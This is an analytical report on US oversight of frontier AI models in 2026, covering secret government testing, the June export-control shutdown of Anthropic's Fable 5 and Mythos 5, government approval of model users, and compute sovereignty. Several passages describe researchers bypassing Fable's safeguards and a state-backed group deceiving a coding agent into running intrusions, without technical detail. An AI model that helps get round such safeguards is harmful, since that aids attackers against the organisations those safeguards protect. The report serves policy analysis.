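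The administration defends the secrecy on national security grounds, arguing that the tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar. A spokesperson said that the fact that some parts are unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There is a good case for hiding the test tasks, because a lab could train its model on published tasks and an attacker could learn from them which weaknesses worry the NSA. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. The White House could disclose who takes part, how long a review lasts and what follows from it, just as examination boards publish their rules without publishing the questions in advance.

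That is roughly what 28 organisations requested on 9 September in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, structure and operational details. The administration has chosen to publish details of this kind about its voluntary safety accord, which six technology companies signed in September. After a meeting in December, it announced deadlines for those companies, including a date for hiring outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

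The signatories also argued that secret rules help the largest labs, a charge Stan (2026) repeats in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Smaller and open-source companies were generally absent from the administration's conversations about the framework, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The large companies may have helped design the rules as well as read them, because Trump's order told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers".

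This advantage is probably real, but it does not affect all small companies equally. A company that publishes its model's weights has little to prepare for if the framework exempts it. The firms that attended the August meeting may not know the threshold any better than their competitors, because the benchmark is classified. Ropes & Gray warns that developers may be unable to tell beforehand whether a model will qualify. A small company with a closed model near the frontier would be worst placed, because it would have to plan its launch without knowing how the review works.

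The choice of trusted partners could also affect competition among the labs' customers. A security company with early access to the best model can find flaws that its rivals will miss, and those rivals do not know how to become trusted partners.

### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

The Commerce Department's testing centre has had trouble keeping a director. It hired one in April and fired him within days, according to a November report by the Associated Press. His replacement, apparently Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre's new name, CAISSI, is in line with a 29 September order that federal agencies should write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order.

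On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In the November report, two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

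Critics quoted in the November report fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan technical experts to make policy on such powerful systems. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security issue, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion. Toh says this sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others think CAISSI could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

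The critics are right about the danger, but the centre already had little independence. Its formal place in the Commerce Department did not stop the administration from firing a director within days or, in June, telling staff to stop publishing model assessments, both before the reported change in reporting lines. The argument about standing also has some merit, since CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the June decision about Anthropic's models, and testers who work near the president's advisers may have more.

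The two views are compatible. CAISI could gain influence inside the government while outsiders learn less about its work. That influence would help if officials acted on unwelcome findings, but outsiders could not check whether they did. If the centre resumed publishing assessments of American models, that would be the best sign that it had kept some independence, especially if one embarrassed a company that had signed the September accord.

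### What officials can do with a bad result

CAISI can test submitted models for several kinds of national-security risk, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and the NSA can add a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. But companies decide whether and when to submit a model. The order gives officials no right to inspect how a lab trains a model or uses it internally before release, and NIST's account of the agreements mentions no such right.

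Nobody has to publish the results. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and nondisclosure terms apply to the models. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards. The centre published its July assessment of Kimi K3, but that did not involve an American company's unreleased work. Members of Congress may have to rely on what the lab or the White House chooses to tell them about an unreleased American model, which makes it harder to hold either to account.

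If a test result worries officials, they can ask the lab to fix the model, and NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements. Officials can also warn other agencies and help trusted partners repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. If a model finds a serious flaw in hospital software, for example, even a few weeks' notice could prevent harm.

Under the order, a lab could release a model on the planned date even if the director of the NSA had designated it as covered because it was extremely good at breaking into networks. To stop the release, the government would need a different legal power, such as the export controls it used in June.

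## Who decides who may use the most capable models?

In the spring of 2026, the labs decided who could use their most capable models. Anthropic picked the organisations that could use Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI vetted applicants for its models with the strongest hacking skills. In June the US government overrode Anthropic with an export-control order, and for a few weeks federal officials approved the users of both companies' newest models. Since then it has been harder to tell who makes the final decision.

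### How the labs choose their users

Both companies practise restricted release, giving only approved users access to a model or its riskiest functions, so that defenders can fix their software before attackers get similar tools.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April for this purpose. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared Mythos Preview would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations without naming them. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. At the list price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, a job that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. The need for approval, much more than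 the price, therefore kept organisations out.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. This standard favours suppliers whose products are very widely used. A water company serving every household in the Netherlands would reach about 18 million people, so Anthropic would have to make an exception to include it.

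Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need tools like these, so the roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of those organisations. But the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic thought that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. If so, admitting many more partners would not have made software proportionally safer.

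OpenAI offered wider access than Anthropic. Dataconomy (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach in April with Anthropic's list of about 50 organisations. By August, OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, accepted individuals as well as organisations and had two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Daybreak Blue, which offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors what they do and requires them to attest that their work is lawful. From 1 September it also required individual users to have hardware security keys.

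The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and Blue access raised that to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%. Whether applicants can use these models for the riskiest work therefore depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI admits them to Red.

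OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to get that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first and Daybreak Blue customers later. Two days after the rating, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Daybreak customers could use it for common defensive tasks, according to Fortune (2026), while everyone else got a version that refused more requests.

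Fortune (2026) reported that the testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Naming them would help attackers choose targets, because these organisations hold a powerful hacking tool. But OpenAI also regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and outsiders cannot check whether it chose testers for how much they had to protect or how much they could spend.

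### Which governments had access

A government may want a model like Mythos either to measure how dangerous it is or to find flaws in government systems. Britain's AISI got access for testing almost immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also lists AISI among the bodies that tried to break the safeguards of a later model, Fable 5, before its launch in June.

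The EU AI Office had still not received Mythos in May. Anthropic named no EU institution as a recipient in its June posts on the expansion of Glasswing and the suspension and return of its models. Some of the new partners abroad may well have been European, but many of the additions were companies or non-profits that maintain important software. A phone company's access to a model doesn't allow its government to test the model or search government networks with it.

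In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down, which created an obstacle for American agencies that wanted to use the company's models. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and adopt the new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). After the government banned the successor, Mythos 5, agencies were among the first users to regain access in late June.

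Allied governments had to wait for the US government as well as for Anthropic. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models while still working with Anthropic on Glasswing's expansion abroad. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials had worried that Mythos had gone to partners too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. If they were right about the provider, the case is a good argument for involving a state in deciding who gets access. A lab can check an applicant's identity and security, but an intelligence service may know who else has influence over the applicant.

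### The June directive, day by day

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division is one of those partners, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about their report.

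Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. He required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

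American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for every customer that night. Better records would have solved only part of the problem, because many businesses build a model into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee can reach a model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated agent. In that case, Anthropic might see only a request from an American company's account.

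Talks with officials began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Google and Zoom, asked the administration to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

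On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the models, whether other companies' models could do the same things, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

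Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. He let organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5 again, and allowed their foreign employees and Anthropic's to use it too. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions. Anthropic was restoring their access by the next day. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable went back on sale worldwide on 1 July.

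| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US institutions, with other Glasswing partners still waiting |

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense because officials could examine Mythos 5's users one at a time, whereas with Fable they had to rely on the safeguards.

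The export rules were poorly suited to the problem. If Fable's safeguards had a dangerous flaw, an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign one, yet Lutnick's letter left Americans free to use the model. It also barred foreign security teams that had no intention of attacking anyone. Export controls restrict people by nationality because they are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals. In June they stopped potential American misuse only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American.

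The shutdown also undercut another of the administration's policies, a programme Trump created in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that cutting off all foreign use of the best models showed that officials no longer cared about the programme's strategy.

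### A legal power that no court has confirmed

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Export-control rules normally apply to published categories of goods and technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

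The law firm Mayer Brown considered this use of the rules new in several ways. The Biden administration had extended controls to some models' weights, but the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology or remote use as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights, which stay on a server. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

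The second ground is also an awkward fit. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But the regulation covers particular countries, and Lutnick used it to restrict all foreigners, including people in allied states who have no military ties.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. The department lifted the controls at the end of June, so the court may never have to decide. The power can be effective even if no court has tested it, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually obey first and argue later, as Anthropic did. By the time a court is ready to rule, the government may already have what it wanted.

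A narrower tool is available under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a control that applies to any model with those features. Labs would then know the threshold in advance, and the department would have to treat all labs alike. But officials would first need to agree on how to measure the danger, and as of June they had not shown anyone outside the talks how they had measured it in Fable.

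### Did Fable need to come down?

Anthropic complied with the order and objected to it on the same evening. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. The company argued that if this were enough to recall a model, no frontier lab could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses.

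Anthropic later ran tests to support this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable had found. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could still get from a Chinese model.

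Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a lot of money at stake. Investors had recently valued it at more than $900 billion, and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Mayer Brown, citing press reports, describes a much more serious bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Outsiders can't determine which account is right without the evidence the government relied on.

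The administration also criticized Anthropic's conduct, saying that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Officials could reasonably have worried that if researchers had found one gap within days of the launch, determined attackers would find a wider one within months. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually, which would unlock most of what the safeguards block. But the same reasoning applies to other labs' models, and Lutnick had singled out Anthropic.

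Anthropic wants a law that lets governments block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company can safely endorse such a law while Congress has not written one, so its support proves little about how it would behave under one. Still, such a law would have changed what happened in June by requiring Lutnick to put his reasons in writing.

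Only Anthropic could make the repair. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says it succeeds over 99% of the time. However, the new classifier interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI rated the old version that highly, the technical case for the shutdown was weak.

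Relying on a manufacturer to fix its product is normal. When a regulator orders a car recall, the carmaker designs the new part. But a car regulator can cite a safety standard that the old part failed, and no such standard existed for an AI model's safeguards. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass of the safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

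If the government adopted this scale, companies would have written the test used to restrict them, and they would have an obvious reason to set a high threshold for restrictions. A published scale would still be better than what happened in June, because Congress and customers could check a score but could hardly check whether Anthropic had been serious enough in a conversation about Amazon's report.

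The settlement also depended on personalities. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. By the end, Anthropic had promised government partners expanded early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for government research. The company says these commitments partly reflect work it was already doing. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a licensing term, although Trump's order of 2 June had carefully avoided introducing licensing.

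For eighteen days, the US government controlled who could use a leading lab's best models. It needed Anthropic to switch them off and repair the safeguards, but the company did both and made further concessions. This is strong evidence against the idea that labs control access to their models, at least in their home country. It is weaker evidence about whether governments have to bargain with labs, because the United States had its own testers and could buy from Anthropic's competitors. A government with neither would have found it much harder to issue the order, and harder to judge when to withdraw it, because it could not have checked the repair.

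### Who approves the partners now?

OpenAI never received such an order. CNN's Hadas Gold reported on 25 June, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), that the White House had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI released the model on those terms the next day, but said in a statement that this should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*).

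A request was probably enough for OpenAI because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic could at least sue over its letter, or wait for a customer to do so, but a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. Neither does a customer whom officials have turned down. Brad Carson, who heads a political fundraising group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that the government can legitimately recall dangerous models, but he called the approach in the Fable case "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

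On 14 July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of software flaws and coordinates their repair. The Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA run it in voluntary collaboration with industry, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Such a body is needed because a few hundred organisations are using AI to find flaws in shared software. Two of them may report the same flaw, or one may find a flaw only another company can repair.

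Three days later, CNBC cited two anonymous people in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) who said the administration was now deciding which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. According to Quartz (2026), one source said that Gold Eagle would create a central body whose agreement Anthropic and OpenAI would need before bringing a partner into a launch. Glasswing and Daybreak would then continue, but the labs would propose partners and officials would choose among them.

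A White House official denied the report. The official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, that cooperation is voluntary, and that companies still decide the timing and extent of a release, according to a summary by the Greek site Reporter.gr. Whether this contradicts the report depends on what "extent" covers. A lab could be free to choose its launch date and how many users get access first while officials still removed names from the list.

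CNBC's sources are more convincing than the denial about what happened in June. Lutnick attached a list of approved users to a signed letter, and Altman described officials going through OpenAI's customers one by one. The claim that Gold Eagle had made this a permanent system is less certain, because it rests on anonymous accounts of a body that was only days old.

Later events give mixed evidence about whether the government or the labs decide. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described companies competing for "trusted partner" status amid confusion about the rules. That they sought the government's favour suggests they did not think the labs alone decided. In the same month, however, OpenAI presented the restrictions on Astra as its own decision under its safety framework, and its announcement does not mention government approval of the testers.

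The administration's public policy has since relaxed. Crowell & Moring observes that the September accord moved away from the June measures and towards what the president called "self-policing". None of the December deadlines reported by CNA covers who may use a model. Lutnick can still write another letter, because the accord is voluntary and the regulation he relied on remains in force. A bank or hospital that wants early access to the next Mythos must therefore persuade a lab to admit it, and may also have to satisfy officials whose criteria it has never seen.

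## Who owns the computing power, and what can states without labs do?

When the US government restricted Fable and Mythos in June 2026, users in allied countries had no way to keep the models running, because the weights were on servers they didn't control. A state that wants to avoid this can train its own model, or at least run someone else's domestically. Either way it needs compute, the chips and data centres that models run on. American companies own most of the world's supply, though several governments can obstruct them.

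### From chip to model

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to chips that Google and Amazon design. All three companies rely on outside factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the chips in American data centres, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

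A few large technology companies then buy the chips and install them in data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

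Google controls both its models and its infrastructure, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute and could lose it in a dispute with its owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five best-resourced American developers at probably under half. A government with enough money could rent some of the rest, but mostly from the same American owners.

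China's share depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data but measures the electricity the chips draw, which puts the share at about 11%. If both figures describe roughly the same chips, Chinese-owned hardware does less than half as much computing per watt as everyone else's. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were located in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

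The Carnegie Endowment expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public compute by 2030, about what those companies were expected to spend in a day and a half.

The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 550,000 current-generation chips, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Publicly funded machines are much smaller. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's main public supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts. The leading labs are building one-gigawatt campuses, which would each draw 200 times as much. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, which together would have fewer chips than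 Colossus 2 has now.

### Who may buy the chips

Because American companies design most of the chips, the US government can decide who gets them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 chipmakers had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000, or roughly a quarter. But Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none of the H200s had arrived by May and that an official described shipments in July as very few. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments, so the number of chips approved is a poor measure of how much computing power China gained.

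In November the department tightened the rules. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres and ordering chips of their own design from foreign factories, and both now require an American licence. South Korea's Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC soon held back some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rules also led Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, to cancel a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips.

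Export licences, however, restrain American labs' foreign competitors and do not slow the labs at home. A government that wants to slow its own labs has to use its control over electricity and building permits.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, told the state's electricity regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving new data-centre connections until they had audited the projects in the queue. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Developers had to disclose their tax incentives, expected power and water use, and owners. ERCOT also postponed its first study of how much power each large project could get.

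The order had large gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that it might not cover projects that generate all their own power, or those in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, counted more than 1,800 projects waiting to connect, most of them data centres. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), however, expected delays for only about 300 large ones. Data centres already connected could keep operating as before.

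Abbott narrowed the gaps on 21 September by extending the pause to environmental permits, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*. A data centre with its own gas turbines can run without the grid, but it still needs an air-pollution permit. The environmental agency still cleared some construction permits after the extension. It then suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

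The pause was very effective at getting information from firms. The electricity regulator had earlier asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. When grid connections were at stake, ERCOT got answers from 93% of 465 projects. A regulator that lacks facts can evidently get them by withholding something the firms need, even if it has no technical expertise of its own.

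The pause did less to restrain building. The environmental agency resumed its permit reviews in November, about two months after stopping them and before ERCOT had published its findings. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX then received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre. The firms had lost a few months on new sites in one state, and they may lose more because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, promised a moratorium until the legislature passes stricter rules.

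Controls of this kind are also not specific to AI. The audit covered cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud storage as well as AI, and it included questions about water, noise and ownership. A state can use its grid to slow the growth of computing power, but that gives it no control over which models a lab trains or what those models can do.

### Access as a form of defence

Most countries have neither a frontier lab nor an indispensable link in the supply chain. Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August 2026 that, for these countries, access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence.

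They first argue that attacks are getting cheaper. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which, it said, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few intrusions succeeded. Defenders can use the same abilities. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database, previously known only to attackers, in time for it to be fixed. But the June directive showed that a foreign government can cut off defenders' access within hours. Attackers are harder to cut off, because they can download open-weight models or deceive a commercial one, as the Chinese group did. A country could therefore lose the best defensive tools and still face attackers whose tools are nearly as good.

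Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They also caution that the account of the espionage campaign comes from Anthropic alone. A country without access still gets some of the benefit. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer. But Microsoft will not check the software that a tax authority or water company wrote for itself, so losing access would matter most for those systems.

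Another objection is that the June ban lasted less than three weeks, and that American labs, which earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, don't want another. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that the directive overrode those same commercial interests, and that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which supports their view.

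### What each layer of protection buys

Woodward and Rogoyski think it is unrealistic for these countries to train frontier models. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion. They recommend several cheaper measures, but each leaves a country dependent on someone else.

| Layer | Indicative cost | What the state still depends on |
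|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of access | Mainly political concessions | The government that gives the guarantee |
| Running models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips and a model from elsewhere |
| Adapting open-weight models | Under $10 million per model | Developers, many of them Chinese, who choose to publish |
| Pooled regional capacity | $3–5 billion per 100,000 chips, shared | Imported chips and the other members |
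| Testing and talent | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Labs' consent to test closed models, and staff who may leave |
| Basic security | No estimate | Software suppliers who repair flaws |

A guarantee is the only one of these that could keep a country supplied with the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies. But such a promise would be hard to enforce against the United States in a crisis, and they point to satellite navigation as a warning. The US stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A guarantee is worth more to a state that can retaliate. The Netherlands has ASML as leverage and Taiwan has TSMC, but Kenya, which hopes to attract data centres with its geothermal power,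 has nothing comparable.

A state can run an open-weight model on its own chips for relatively little money. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a large cluster, 64 chips would cost between $2 million and $3.2 million, which almost any government could afford. The figure in the table is higher because serving a whole administration would take many such sets, plus engineers and secure buildings. A state that holds both the chips and the weights can keep using the model regardless of what foreign officials decide.

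Open weights protect a state well against a sudden loss of access. Their main drawback is that a stored model doesn't improve, so they offer little protection against falling behind. An older model is often good enough for sorting through logs or reviewing code, but it may miss a flaw that an attacker's newer model finds.

New open-weight models might also stop coming. China could restrict what its companies publish, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 founders and companies objected, as did a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a hosting service can close. If publication stopped, a determined state could still train an older kind of model. Better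 algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so three years of progress reduces it roughly twentyfold.

Testers cost far less than data centres, and a country needs them to judge whether its fallback is good enough. But it can easily lose them to better-paid jobs abroad. That risk may be shrinking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in 2025.

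Basic security protects a country no matter who supplies its models, and Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on it almost certainly buys more protection than one spent on training. They wrote in August that AI did not create access where basic security was sound. AISI's Zero Energy results in December weaken that claim, although nobody was defending that network. Patching and monitoring are still worth paying for, but they now look like a weaker substitute for access to good models.

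### What Britain, the EU and the UAE have bought

Britain is mainly buying the ability to run and test models. Its public AI capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, and the government plans a £750 million national supercomputer for 2030. A £500 million investment programme backs domestic AI companies, and a consortium of British firms is building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, but none of these four efforts would have kept Fable available in June.

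The European Union is pooling money to build large AI computing centres, called gigafactories, which European-led consortia are to run. Its InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion. Pooling gives smaller member states access to machines they could not afford alone. But the chips are imported, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, which makes training models more expensive.

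The United Arab Emirates has spent the most of the three, reportedly about $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own open-weight Falcon models and an agreement with the United States on a five-gigawatt campus, with a thousand times the electrical power of Isambard-AI. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The deal gives the country more compute than Britain or the EU has planned, but also gives Washington a say in Emirati foreign policy.

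American suppliers are hard to avoid. About 70% of the national projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The think tank concluded that governments that build national data centres to escape American clouds mostly swap one dependence on American suppliers for another. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) cites a Canadian report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company control 85% of Canada's cloud resources.

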